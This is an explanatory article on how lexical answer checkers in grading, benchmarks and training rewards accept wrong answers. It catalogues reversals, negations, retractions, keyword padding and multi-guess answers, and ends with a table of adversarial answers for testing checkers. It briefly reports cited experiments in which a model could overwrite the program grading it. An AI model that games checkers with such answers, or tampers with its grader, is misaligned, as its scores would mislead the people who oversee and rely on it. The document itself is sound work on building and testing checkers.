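# Lexical answer checkers in automated grading and the wrong answers they accept

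## What a lexical answer checker is and how it can be wrong

A lexical answer checker is a program that marks a free-text answer by its wording. It either compares the answer's words or characters with those of a reference answer, which an examiner or the makers of a dataset have recorded as correct, or looks for words from a list. If the match is close enough, it marks the answer correct, and otherwise incorrect. Such programs cost almost nothing to run, give the same verdict every time, and follow a rule that anyone can read. However, they can accept a wrong answer that contains all the expected words and reject a correct answer that contains none of them.

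Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, write a checker as a function V(x, y, y*), where x is the question, y the response and y* the reference answer. The function equals 1 if the checker accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. Some checkers produce a score instead, and a cut-off turns the score into a verdict. The notation covers both a language model prompted to compare meanings and a test of whether two strings are identical. A checker is lexical when its verdict depends only on words or characters, and many of the simplest rules don't use x.

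Checkers have three main uses. The first is marking students' answers. In *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013), a competition between marking programs, each program was given a question, a reference answer and a student answer of one or two sentences, and had to label the student answer. The second is scoring language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with recorded answers. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an evaluator that takes a question, a model's response and a list of acceptable answers, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". The third is supplying the reward when developers train a language model. The model writes several responses to a question, the checker gives each a 1 or a 0, and training makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely.

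### One question, five responses

In the table below, the question is "Why does ice float on water?" and the reference answer is "Ice is less dense than water". The last column shows how many of the reference answer's six words appear in each response.

| Name | Response | Right or wrong | Reference words present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | It has a lower density. | Right | 0 of 6 |
| Reversal | Water is less dense than ice. | Wrong | 6 of 6 |
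| Negation | Ice is not less dense than water. | Wrong | 6 of 6 |
| Word list | ice, water, less, dense | Wrong | 4 of 6 |
| Retraction | Ice is less dense than water. That is false. | Wrong | 6 of 6 |

The paraphrase is right, but on its own it is hardly a complete statement, because it leaves out what "it" is and what the density is lower than. The question supplies both. Dzikovska and colleagues noticed that students often skip what the question has already said, while reference answers tend to repeat it. In one of their examples, the question is how to find out which of two minerals is harder, and a student writes that the harder one will leave a scratch on the other. That answer is correct even though it names neither mineral. They therefore asked whether the question and the student's answer together imply the reference answer. Whether an answer is correct can also depend on the question.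 The same five words about lower density would be wrong as an answer to "Why does a stone sink in water?"

The reversal uses the same words as the reference answer but swaps "ice" and "water", and if it were true, ice would sink. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, name this as the main limitation of scoring by surface text. They had three language models score 996 school science answers, giving one score for whether the answer contained the needed concepts and another for whether it related them correctly. For all three models, the relation score correlated more strongly with the official mark than the concept score did, though DeepSeek's two correlations were nearly the same (.605 and .587).

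The negation adds a single word and denies the explanation. The word list makes no claim, since it doesn't show which of the two substances the writer thinks is less dense. A generous teacher might give some credit for the vocabulary, but under the definitions of Dzikovska and colleagues, an answer that stays on the topic without giving the necessary information is "irrelevant", and only a complete and correct paraphrase of the reference answer is "correct". A list can be a bigger problem when the reference answer is one word. In *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) imagine a student who does not know what pandas eat and writes "banana bamboo carrots grass". The list includes the right answer, but a teacher would hold the other three guesses against the student.

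The retraction contains the reference answer letter for letter and then withdraws it. A person who reads both sentences concludes that the writer rejects the explanation, or at best contradicts himself. Language models produce such answers without any intent to deceive. Wang and colleagues report responses that contain the reference answer but negate it, or use it only as part of another claim.

The one correct response, a paraphrase, shares fewer words with the reference answer than any of the four wrong ones, so no cut-off on the number of shared words can accept it and reject them.

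### False accepts and false rejects

A false accept is a wrong answer that the checker marks correct. A false reject is a correct answer that it marks wrong. Much of the literature calls them false positives and false negatives. To count either, one needs a second verdict to treat as the truth, normally a human marker's. Here are ten invented verdicts from one checker, set against a human marker's:

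| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 4 | 2 (false rejects) | 6 |
| Answer is wrong | 1 (false accept) | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The false accept rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts (here 1 of 4, or 25%). The false reject rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects (2 of 6, or 33%). Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct (4 of 5, or 80%). Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts (4 of 6, or 67%), which equals one minus the false reject rate.

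Precision can't be calculated from the false accept rate alone, because it also depends on how many wrong answers come in. If the same checker receives 6 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, and both error rates stay the same, it accepts 4 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. Its precision drops from 80% to 29%.

Raw counts mislead for the same reason. In the study by Zhao and Li, the GPT-based scorer made 77 false accepts and 77 false rejects. The recall they report implies that only 250 of the 996 answers were correct, so the false accept rate was about 10% and the false reject rate about 31%. Overall agreement with the official labels can be just as misleading. A measure of word overlap between the student answer and the reference answer, with a cut-off chosen on the same data, agreed with the labels on 69.4% of the answers, while a program that rejected every answer would have agreed on 74.9%.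 Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it is higher for word overlap (.317) than it would be for the program that rejects everything (zero).

A grader with perfect precision can also have low recall. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) ran a data-analysis agent (a language-model system that writes and executes code) on 153 questions with numerical answers, and a human reader judged 72 of its answers right and 81 wrong. None of the automatic graders accepted a wrong answer, so their precision was perfect, but their recall ranged from 26% to 97%. A rule-based grader that took the last number in the agent's output as its answer had the lowest recall. Its recall rose to 86% with a better program for answer extraction, the step that picks out the part of a response to compare. This program first searched for the passage most likely to contain the answer. A grader that used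 a language model both to find the answer and to compare it reached 97%.

How much each error matters depends on how the checker is used. A false reject denies a student a mark they earned, and on a benchmark it can change the ranking. Wang and colleagues compared word matching with human verdicts on a set of real search questions. Word matching scored an older retrieval-based system at 59.2% and ChatGPT-3.5 at 57.9%, while human markers scored them at 68.9% and 73.0%, which reversed their order. This is partly because the older system had to match a reference answer exactly, while ChatGPT's longer responses only had to contain one. A false accept gives credit for a mistake, and when the checker supplies a training reward, it reinforces that mistake in the model.

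### Ordinary answers and adversarial answers

An adversarial answer is a wrong answer that someone writes, or a search finds, in order to get past a checker. A student who is honestly mistaken can write the same words without that purpose. Honest contradictions are not rare. In the two collections of student answers that Dzikovska and colleagues used for training, 10% of the answers in one and 27% in the other explicitly contradicted the reference answer. Ding and colleagues add that an adversarial answer used in a test must be definitely wrong in content. Rewording a correct answer without changing its meaning produces another correct answer, so a checker that accepts it has made no error.

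The usual way to validate a checker is to collect ordinary answers, have people mark them, and report how often the checker agrees. This agreement rate is a poor guide to how the checker handles adversarial answers. Suppose 1,000 students answer the ice question, 600 correctly and 400 incorrectly, and 4 of the wrong answers are bare word lists. A checker that accepts every word list and judges everything else perfectly agrees with the human markers on 99.6% of the answers, and its false accept rate is 1%. Suppose that the next year, the 400 students who do not know the answer have heard that a list of key terms passes, and all of them write one. The same checker now has a false accept rate of 100% and agrees with the markers on only 60% of the answers.

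High agreement with human graders can hide a one-sided error, even when nobody is trying to cheat. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of questions about crowded images, first checked each answer for an exact match and passed the answers that didn't match to a language model. A human audit of six runs of 300 questions each found agreement above 95% in every run. Of the 64 disagreements, 61 were wrong answers that the procedure had accepted and 3 were correct answers that it had rejected, giving a false accept rate of about 6% and a false reject rate of about 0.4%.

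A checker's measured false accept rate depends largely on which wrong answers are in the test sample. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) provides an example from a neighbouring problem, deciding whether two company names belong to the same corporate family. A matcher that compared three-character sequences made no false accepts on unrelated names paired at random, but it accepted 4.6% of unrelated pairs that shared a distinctive word. Company names differ from exam answers, but the parallel is close. Wrong answers about another topic correspond to the random pairs, while the reversal and the negation correspond to the pairs that share a distinctive word.

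A grading system can agree better with human markers than another system does and still give marks to more wrong answers. Ding and colleagues trained a neural network and a simpler classifier, which used short sequences of characters and words, on real student answers to ten exam questions. On real answers, the neural network agreed better with the human marks, scoring 77.05% against 67.3% on a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. But it gave a score of zero to only 53% of generated wrong answers, against about 77% for the simpler system. The study compared only two systems, and both learned from marked examples instead of comparing each answer with one reference answer. The size of the gap may therefore not carry over to a plain word matcher, but the result is still a reason to test agreement with human markers and resistance to wrong answers separately.

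Zheng and Hsu's result calls for the same caution. Their rule-based grader accepted none of 81 ordinary wrong answers, which is a good result, though a single person assigned the human labels and had seen the automatic grades while sorting the cases. But the grader took up to three candidate numbers from a response and used the one closest to the reference answer. An agent that ended with three different guesses would therefore pass if any one of them was within 2%, and the experiment gave the agent no reason to try this.

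People have a reason to game a checker when marks carry consequences. Higgins and Heilman (2014) argued in *Managing What We Can Measure* that the spread of automated scoring into American state assessments made it critical to investigate how easily students could game it. A model in training needs no such motive, because its training rewards any answer the checker accepts.

### Fooling the comparison and tampering with the software

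A verdict can be wrong even when the comparison is correct. Gupta and Joshi list four places where errors enter when a checker supplies a training reward: the reference answer, the extraction of the answer, the checker itself, and any access that lets the model alter the checker or its surroundings. If the answer key says that ice is denser than water, a checker that compares answers perfectly will reward a response that repeats the mistake. Wang and colleagues found factual errors in the reference answers of two widely used question sets. They kept the answers whose errors were not severe and judged responses against them.

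Tampering with the grading software is a separate problem from submitting adversarial answers. Gupta and Joshi describe training experiments in which a model could overwrite the program that tested its work. A model that does this collects the reward whatever it has written. Improving the matching rule would not prevent this, so the remedy is to keep the grading program out of the model's reach. An adversarial answer is ordinary text that leads the matching rule to return the wrong result even though the checker runs as intended. The false accepts inherent to lexical checking are of this second kind, and someone who can only submit an answer can produce them.

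## Choosing a matching rule, and the wrong answers each rule accepts

Most lexical checkers work in four stages. They extract the part of the response to compare, normalize it and the reference answer to remove trivial differences, score the pair with a comparison rule, and use a threshold to turn the score into a verdict. If there are several reference answers, the checker normally keeps the best score.

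```
candidate = normalize(extract(response))
score     = best of compare(candidate, normalize(r)) over all reference answers r
verdict   = accept if score >= threshold, otherwise reject
```

Any stage of a checker can let a wrong answer through. Even the strictest comparison rule will accept the retracted answer from the ice example ("Ice is less dense than water. That is false.") if the extraction step keeps only the first sentence.

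### Extraction

Language models usually reason first and answer at the end, so a program has to find the answer in the response, typically with regular expressions (patterns that describe the text to look for). This step is unnecessary when a student types into a box marked "answer". A strict program requires a marker, such as a final line that starts with an agreed symbol, and treats a response without one as having no answer. It extracts only what the writer presented as the answer, but it fails correct responses in the wrong format. A loose program takes whatever looks like an answer, such as the last number in the text.

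*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three extractors on the same set of model outputs. A strict marker rule marked 1,159 answers as correct. Taking the last number marked 1,192, partly because some responses continued after the marker or gave their final value later. A looser heuristic marked only 720, because its patterns also matched intermediate arithmetic. These counts don't show how many of the accepted answers were actually right, so a higher count alone is no reason to prefer an extractor.

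*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), a study of a multilingual mathematics benchmark, adopted the last-number rule in place of an extractor that looked for a fixed phrase in each language and assumed that a full stop marks the decimal, although French and German use a comma. The last-number rule did better, but the study acknowledges that it is easy to construct cases that defeat it. For example, if the reference answer is 12 and the response is "The answer is 15, certainly not 12," the rule extracts 12, which every later stage will accept as correct.

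Fallback rules need particular scrutiny. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice benchmark with options lettered A to J. *ABCD* (2026) explains that the benchmark's standard code takes any stand-alone letter from A to J as the answer when more specific patterns find no match, so the response "I do not know" is graded as option I. *ABCD* replaced the fallback, but also found that for most models about 98% of outputs matched the specific patterns, so the flaw changes few verdicts on ordinary outputs.

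When a response contains several candidates, the program needs a rule for choosing one. *EffGen* (2026), a system for running small language models as agents, takes the first letter in multiple-choice answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) takes the last boxed expression, because a model may have revised its answer. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) includes a mode that accepts a letter only if it finds exactly one match. Taking the first candidate can select an answer the writer later dropped, and taking the last can select one the writer was ruling out. Requiring a single candidate rejects lists of guesses, but it also rejects a correct answer that discusses the alternatives. All three rules are safer than choosing the candidate closest to the reference answer, as the data-analysis grader in Zheng and Hsu's study did.

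### Normalization

The usual way to normalize answers before comparing them goes back to *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset whose scoring ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *BOS Summary* (2026) lists the steps now commonly used: convert to lower case, remove punctuation and articles, and collapse repeated spaces. Without these steps, a student would lose the mark for a capital letter or a missing full stop.

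Each normalization step treats certain different texts as the same, which produces a false match when the difference carried meaning. Removing articles turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin", so the answer "vitamin" becomes an exact match. Removing all punctuation turns 3.5 into 35. Stemming, which strips word endings so that "melts" and "melting" match, can also merge unrelated words. The widely used Porter stemmer reduces "universe" and "university" to the same stem.

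Removing stop words (very frequent words such as "is" and "than") is even riskier. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) describes this as common practice before scoring. Some standard lists of stop words include "not", which reduces both "Ice is less dense than water" and "Ice is not less dense than water" to "ice less dense water". A checker that requires identical strings then accepts the wrong answer.

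The same recipe also fails to match some equivalent answers. The human testers of *Quasar* (2017), a question-answering dataset, lost credit for entering "0" where the reference answer was "zero". Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that dates a game's release to "September 8, 2010" when the reference answer is "8 September 2010". An examiner can fix such cases by adding a normalization rule or another reference answer. Adding a reference answer is usually safer, because a new rule affects every question in the test, often in ways nobody has checked.

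### Four comparison rules on the ice answers

In the formulas below, m is the number of words in the response, n is the number in the reference answer, and s is the number they share, all counted after normalization.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the two texts are identical, otherwise 0 |
| Containment match | 1 if the reference answer occurs unbroken inside the response, otherwise 0 |
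| Token F1 | 2s / (m + n) |
| Keyword checker | One point for each listed word that occurs anywhere in the response |

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of s/m, the share of the response's words found in the reference answer, and s/n, the share of the reference answer's words found in the response. This is 2(s/m)(s/n) / (s/m + s/n), which simplifies to 2s/(m + n). *BOS Summary* and many other papers call the two shares precision and recall, but these shares describe words within one answer and are unrelated to the precision and recall of a checker. Repeated words count only as often as they occur in both texts, a convention that *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes explicit by comparing the two texts as multisets (collections that record how many times each item occurs).

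For the ice question, n is 6. The keyword list is "ice", "water", "less" and "dense", and a response needs three points to pass. Every rule is applied to the whole response after the standard normalization.

| Response | Right or wrong | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 | Keyword points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Right | 0 | 0 | 2×0 / (4+6) = 0 | 0 |
| Reversal | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 2×6 / (6+6) = 1.00 | 4 |
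| Negation | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 2×6 / (7+6) = 0.92 | 4 |
| Word list | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 2×4 / (4+6) = 0.80 | 4 |
| Retraction | Wrong | 0 | 1 | 2×6 / (9+6) = 0.80 | 4 |

Exact match correctly rejects the four wrong answers but also rejects the paraphrase, which is correct. Containment also rejects the paraphrase, and it accepts one wrong answer, the retraction. Token F1, the keyword checker and a plain count of shared words all score the four wrong answers above the paraphrase, so any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts all four wrong answers.

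The paraphrase leaves much unsaid, but a fuller one hardly does better. "Ice has a lower density than water" shares three words with the reference answer and gets a token F1 of 0.50, still below every wrong answer in the table. Adding synonyms to the keyword list, so that "lower" counts as "less" and "density" as "dense", raises the original paraphrase to two points out of four, but the wrong answers still get all four. Token F1 also gives a correct answer that begins with "because" the same score as the negation. "Because ice is less dense than water" has seven words, six of them shared with the reference answer, and scores 12/13, as the negation does, since "because" and "not" each count as one extra word.

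Each rule still suits some tasks. Exact match suits answers with one accepted form, such as a name or a year, but it is too strict for longer ones. In *SQuAD*, one person's answers matched another's exactly on only 77.0% of questions, while the average token F1 was 86.8%. Most of the gap came from harmless choices about which words to include ("monsoon trough" or "movement of the monsoon trough"). Token F1 gives partial credit for such answers, so it suits systems that copy a passage out of a text. Containment suits chatty responses that wrap a short answer in a sentence. A keyword checker is reasonable when the question asks for a set of items in any order, such as the planets, but it needs some penalty for wrong items, or a student can pass by listing everything.

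### Why word counts cannot detect a reversed claim

The reversal gets a perfect score because the score depends only on how often each word occurs. Reordering the words of any response leaves those counts unchanged, so the score stays the same. The verdict stays the same too, because the threshold is applied only to the score.

If the correct answer is "A is less dense than B", a checker that ignores word order must also accept the false claim "B is less dense than A", or reject both, because the two contain the same words. The same problem affects "A defeated B", "A causes B" and any other statement whose meaning changes when the two sides are swapped. No choice of keywords, word weights or threshold can fix this. In *'Tis but Thy Name*, Huang (2022) similarly complains that overlap scores in general favour illogical outputs that happen to contain the reference answer's words.

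The problem occurs with real exam material, even when no one is trying to fool the checker. Bulian and colleagues give the example of a question about how two classes of computational problems, NP and co-NP, are believed to be related. The reference answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP". A system answered "P is not equal to NP", a claim about a different pair of classes, and scored above 0.8.

Counting pairs of neighbouring words (two-word n-grams) takes some account of word order. The reference answer has five such pairs, from "ice is" to "than water". The reversal shares three of them, so its F1 falls from 1.00 over single words to 0.60 over pairs. The word list falls to 0.25. But the negation still scores 0.73 and the retraction 0.77, while the fuller correct paraphrase drops to 0.20. Longer sequences are more sensitive to order but less tolerant of rewording, so correct answers in new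 words also score lower.

*MeeQA* (2023), a dataset of questions about meeting transcripts, avoids the reordering problem in another way. Its answers are long passages from the transcript, and the score compares the positions of the chosen words in the transcript instead of the words themselves. This works only when both answers come from a source text, so it can't score an explanation that a student writes from scratch.

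An examiner can also write a regular expression that fixes the order, for example "ice is", then either "less dense" or "lower in density", then "than water". This accepts both phrasings and rejects the reversal, "water is less dense than ice". If the pattern allows any words between "ice" and "less dense", however, it also accepts "ice is not less dense than water". Higgins, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?*, report that the winner of a 2012 short-answer scoring competition put a lot of manual work into patterns for the key ideas in each question. They doubt that the approach scales to large numbers of questions.

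### Mentioning an answer without asserting it

Containment checks only whether the reference answer occurs as a string in the response. It rejects the reversal because the words are in a different order, but it ignores any text around the string. If the reference answer is "Edward Hopper", the rule accepts both "It was Edward Hopper" and "It was not Edward Hopper".

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), a study of how language models change their answers under questioning, acknowledges that its containment rule can accept "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the correct answer is Edward Hopper. Tran screened most models' answers for this problem with a regular expression that looks for negation, and had a language model read one model's long answers in full. A negation filter catches the plainest cases but would miss an example from Wang and colleagues, in which the response to a question about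 who wrote *The Great Gatsby* says that Hemingway and F. Scott Fitzgerald were close friends, but that Hemingway wrote *The Old Man and the Sea*. The response names Fitzgerald and contains no negation, but it never says who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A crude filter also rejects some correct answers, such as "not Norman Rockwell but Edward Hopper".

A wrong answer can contain the reference word in a different sense. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, give the example of a question about what people call moving quickly on foot, when both feet aren't always touching the ground. The reference answer is "run" and the response is "A bank run". A substring check accepts this response, even though a bank run is a rush of depositors to withdraw their money. Requiring a whole-word match would reject "trunk" and "prune", which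 also contain the letters "run", but it would still accept "a bank run". Short reference answers are most prone to this error because common words appear in more phrases.

Kapoor and colleagues also point out that a verbose model may give many wrong answers along with the right one. When they graded one model's answers in five subject areas, accuracy under containment differed from accuracy under human grading by 12.4 to 22.8 percentage points (16.8 on average). That gap can come from correct rewordings the rule rejects as well as wrong answers it accepts, so it doesn't show how much of the error was false accepts.

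Tran's rule also accepts a response that is contained in the reference answer. This lets it correctly accept "Hopper" when the reference answer is "Edward Hopper", but it would also accept "Edward". On the ice question, it would accept the single word "water".

### Raising a score by adding words

A keyword checker never takes points away, so a longer answer can't do worse than a shorter one that it includes. The same weakness can appear in scorers trained on marked answers. A trained scorer needs no reference answer. It turns each answer into a list of features, such as which words and which short sequences of words or characters occur, and learns from human marks how much each feature should count. In the simplest version the score is a sum:

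score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here xᵢ is 1 if feature i occurs in the answer and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the learned weight and b is a constant. If word i has a positive weight and isn't yet in the answer, adding it raises the score by wᵢ. Suppose a scorer has learned the weights 1.2 for "density", 0.7 for "molecules" and 0.6 for "less", gives no weight to other words, and passes answers that score at least 2. "Ice floats because it is cold" scores 0. "Ice floats because it is cold. Density, molecules, less" scores 2.5 and passes, although the explanation is as wrong as before. If words like "cold" had negative weights, the student would have to add more words, but could still pass if the unused words had enough positive weight.

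Unlike the four rules in the table, which all reject the paraphrase "lower density", a trained scorer can learn to accept it if enough students in the training data wrote it and received the mark. Character sequences help with misspellings. "Watter" doesn't match "water" as a whole word, but it contains two of the three three-character sequences in "water". Higgins and colleagues used character sequences for this reason, and note that the leading systems in the 2012 competition relied heavily on lexical features like these.

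Surface features predict marks well because, in ordinary answers, they go together with understanding. Early research on essay scoring found that length alone correlates strongly with human marks. Once test-takers learn to produce these features without understanding the material, the scorer becomes unreliable.

Matching character sequences can also accept wrong answers. "Insoluble" contains every three-character sequence in "soluble", so a rule that checks only for those sequences would accept it when the correct answer is "soluble". *JaQuAD* (2022), a Japanese question-answering dataset, computes F1 over single characters because Japanese has no spaces between words, and gives an example of two texts that share a character by coincidence.

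Some trained scorers average the outputs of many decision trees, a standard alternative to a simple sum. Adding a word to an answer can lower its score under this method, so the padding argument doesn't apply directly. The reordering argument still applies if the features are single words.

Token F1 discourages padding because adding a word that isn't in the reference answer lowers the score. Adding a word that the reference answer contains and the response still lacks always raises it. If the response has m words, the reference answer has n, and they share s, the score goes from 2s/(m+n) to 2(s+1)/(m+1+n), which is higher because m+n is always greater than s. A student who can guess the vocabulary of the reference answer can therefore raise their score by writing every word of it once, in any order.

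### Setting the threshold

*SQuAD* averaged token F1 over all questions, so it needed no pass mark. Token F1 still gives the reversed ice claim full credit and the correct paraphrase none. Marking single answers right or wrong, or supplying a reward of 1 or 0, requires a cut-off.

No token F1 cut-off separates the correct ice answers from the wrong ones. A cut-off just above 12/13 rejects the negation, but it also rejects the correct answer that begins with "because". A cut-off of 1.0, the maximum, accepts only the reference answer and its reorderings, but these include the reversal. Huang states that no threshold on the F1 score correlates well with correctness.

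Bulian and colleagues collected over 23,000 human ratings of whether an answer could stand in for the reference answer on *SQuAD* questions, leaving out exact matches. Every band of scores above zero contained a sizeable portion of equivalent answers, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean "twice as correct" as 0.3. Some answers at the top of the scale failed because of a single word. For example, "June" scored 0.66 against "every June", but the raters didn't consider them equivalent.

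Some checkers instead allow a limited number of spelling differences. *EffGen* describes a fallback for short answers that accepts a response within two edits of the reference answer, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. This rule accepts the misspelling "Einstien", but it would also accept "Austria" for "Australia" and "Iran" for "Iraq". Any year from 1900 to 1999 is within two edits of any other, so for a question about a twentieth-century date the rule would check little more than the century. Allowing a fixed number of edits makes sense only when the answer is a long word, and it is never suitable for numbers.

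### The case for strict rules, and the cost of loosening them

People still use lexical rules despite these failures because the rules are cheap to run, repeatable, and simple enough that a reader can work out the failures by hand. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared lexical rules and language-model judges with human markers on quiz questions. Many of the language-model judges sometimes rejected an answer copied word for word from the reference answers, an error that exact match can't make. Tran planned to use a language-model judge as a second scorer, but it fell short of the minimum accuracy he had set in advance, and containment remained his main rule.

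Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer when the expected answers are short and tightly specified. Wang and colleagues applied exact match to a system with short answers and containment to four systems with long ones, then classified 100 of the rule's errors for each system. False accepts made up 1 of the 100 errors under exact match and 5 or 6 of each 100 under containment. Combined with the study's error rates and human verdicts, these counts imply that exact match accepted roughly 0.4% of wrong answers and containment 2% to 5%. The estimates are rough because each rests on at most six false accepts, and the systems differed as well as the rules. They also describe ordinary mistakes, not answers written to fool the checker.

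Strict matching rules reject many correct answers. In the ratings by Bulian and colleagues, 55% of the answer pairs that failed exact match were equivalent. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of recall failures in language models, reports lower scores under exact match than under a language-model judge, because exact match rejects correct answers that contain extra words.

How much a matching rule's errors matter depends partly on whether the scores are used to grade individual answers or to rank systems. A student whose correct answer is rejected gets the wrong mark, but a ranking of models doesn't change if the rule lowers every model's score equally. Thakur and colleagues found that containment ranked nine models almost exactly as human markers did (a rank correlation of 0.99), though it often disagreed with them about single answers. Wang and colleagues saw two systems change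 places, but the human marks for those two were only about four points apart, and each system was checked with a different matching rule. A lexical ranking is more believable when the gaps are wide and every system answers in the same format.

Sometimes it is better to change the question than the matching rule. For example, "Why does ice float?" can be replaced with "Which is less dense, ice or water?" Exact match against the reference answer "ice" grades the new question almost without error. But a student who guesses has a 50% chance of being right, and the question no longer tests whether the student can explain why ice floats. Anyone who needs to test the explanation will eventually want a rule that accepts more phrasings.

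| Change to the rule | Correct answer it rescues | Wrong answer it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Containment instead of exact match | Because ice is less dense than water. | Ice is less dense than water. That is false. |
| Containment in either direction | "Hopper" for "Edward Hopper" | "Edward" for "Edward Hopper" |
| Removing stop words, including "not" | Ice: less dense than water. | Ice is not less dense than water. |
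| Allowing two edits | "Einstien" for "Einstein" | "Austria" for "Australia" |
| Token F1 of at least 0.5 | Ice has a lower density than water. | Water is less dense than ice. |

With each of these changes, the rule still accepts everything it did before and can accept more, so the number of false accepts on a given set of answers can only stay the same or rise. Lowering a threshold or adding a fallback has the same effect. Adding a condition, such as a negation filter, can reduce false accepts, and the only new errors it can introduce are false rejects.

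Adding reference answers also loosens a rule, but which new answers it accepts depends on the comparison. If the examiner adds "It has a lower density" to the ice question, exact match newly accepts only that sentence and trivial variants of it. Someone has to think of each phrasing, and Bulian and colleagues warn that collecting more is expensive and brings diminishing returns. Under token F1, the same addition also lets in similarly worded sentences. "It has a higher density", which would make ice sink, shares three of its four words with the new reference, ignoring the article, and scores 0.75.

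## Writing wrong answers to test a checker

A working checker combines extraction, normalization, a comparison rule and a threshold, and its author rarely foresees every way they interact. Test answers can expose gaps that people miss when reading the code. Each test case consists of a question, a reference answer, a response, and a label marking the response as right or wrong. The tester has to label the response before running the checker, because a label copied from the checker's output would hide its mistakes.

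### Answers that are wrong by construction

To write an adversarial answer, a tester has to change the meaning of a correct answer or reword a wrong one without changing its meaning. Synonym swaps and other edits that keep the meaning leave a correct answer correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which set out a general method for testing language software, calls a test "directional" if the edit should change the program's output in a known way, and an "invariance" test if the output should stay the same.

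*GradingAttack* (2026) describes an attack in which Filighera and colleagues inserted adjectives and adverbs into incorrect student responses. The responses normally stay incorrect, but some adverbs narrow a claim enough to make it true. For example, "Mammals lay eggs" is wrong as a general statement, but adding "rarely" before "lay" makes it right. The list of words to insert should therefore exclude "rarely", "partly", "almost" and similar words.

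The labels on a language model's failed answers are unreliable, though collecting these answers may take less work than writing wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study's set of supposedly wrong model answers, 16.4% were correct, because reference answers were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models write checkers for agent tasks, such as calling software tools or repairing code. Before running any checker, the researchers labelled each of the 4,993 test cases from the task's requirements and the change they had made to the solution. They then ran the tasks' existing checkers on every case and settled each disagreement by checking the requirements. They dropped 45 of 267 tasks because the existing materials were faulty, 35 of them because a program counted skipped tests as passed. They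 also confirmed that no task contained two identical inputs with opposite labels, which can easily happen when a program generates both the right and the wrong answers.

### Writing down the acceptance rule

The list "banana bamboo carrots grass" is a guess when the question asks what pandas eat, but a complete answer to "Name four plants". Labeling such a response requires a written rule for how many answers the question asks for and how a wrong extra answer affects the grade. The rule should also cover whether a later statement overrides an earlier one, which formats and units are acceptable, and how much rounding is allowed.

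*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) includes a case where checkers disagreed about a response with two boxed answers. The reference answer to a mathematics problem was two lists of four numbers, and the response put each list in its own box, the usual marker for a final answer. One rule-based checker and a language model accepted it, while two other rule-based checkers rejected it. The response fails under a rule that allows one boxed answer but passes under a rule that asks for every solution, so any error lies with whoever didn't specify the rule.

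Format requirements cause similar disputes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, count a response that ignores a stated format as a true failure, and their checklist includes stating the format in the task. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested checkers that supply training rewards, and required responses to mark the final answer. The open-source mathematics checker math-verify accepted responses that gave the right value in running text without the marker. Ray scored these as false accepts but described them as a mismatch between two rules about acceptable answers, and someone with a looser rule would call the same responses correct.

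Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, handled disputed forms by listing in advance which kinds of input each checker is supposed to support, and published the list so that others could contest it. Xin put boxes, units and openings such as "The answer is" in a separate class, and reported how each checker treated them but did not count the results as errors.

### The families of wrong answers

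The table gives one example of each family. Unless a row is marked otherwise, the question is "Why do we see lightning before we hear thunder?" and the reference answer is "Light travels faster than sound". The keyword checker accepts any answer that contains at least three of the words "light", "travels", "faster" and "sound". The rows with numbers use a different question: "Thunder arrives 5 seconds after the flash, and sound travels 340 metres per second. How many metres away is the storm?" Its reference answer is "1700". Each question requires a single answer, and a later statement overrides an earlier one.

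| Family | Instance | A rule that accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed roles | Sound travels faster than light. | Token F1 (1.00), keyword checker |
| Inserted negation | Light never travels faster than sound. | Token F1 (0.91), keyword checker |
| Key terms listed | light, sound, travels, faster | Token F1 (0.89), keyword checker |
| Question copied back | "Which travels faster, light or sound?" given as the answer to itself | Containment, if the reference answer is "light" |
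| Several candidates | 1500, 1700 or 2000 | Containment |
| Right answer withdrawn | Light travels faster than sound. No, they travel equally fast. | Containment |
| Right number, wrong result | 5 × 340 = 1700, and half of that is 850. | Containment |
| Fluent but off the point | Thunder is the sound of hot air expanding, and it travels faster on warm days. | Keyword checker |
| Shuffled words | sound faster light than travels | Token F1 (1.00), keyword checker |
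| Non-words | lightra velsound fasterth | Keyword checker that searches inside words |
| Empty response | (nothing) | Containment in either direction |

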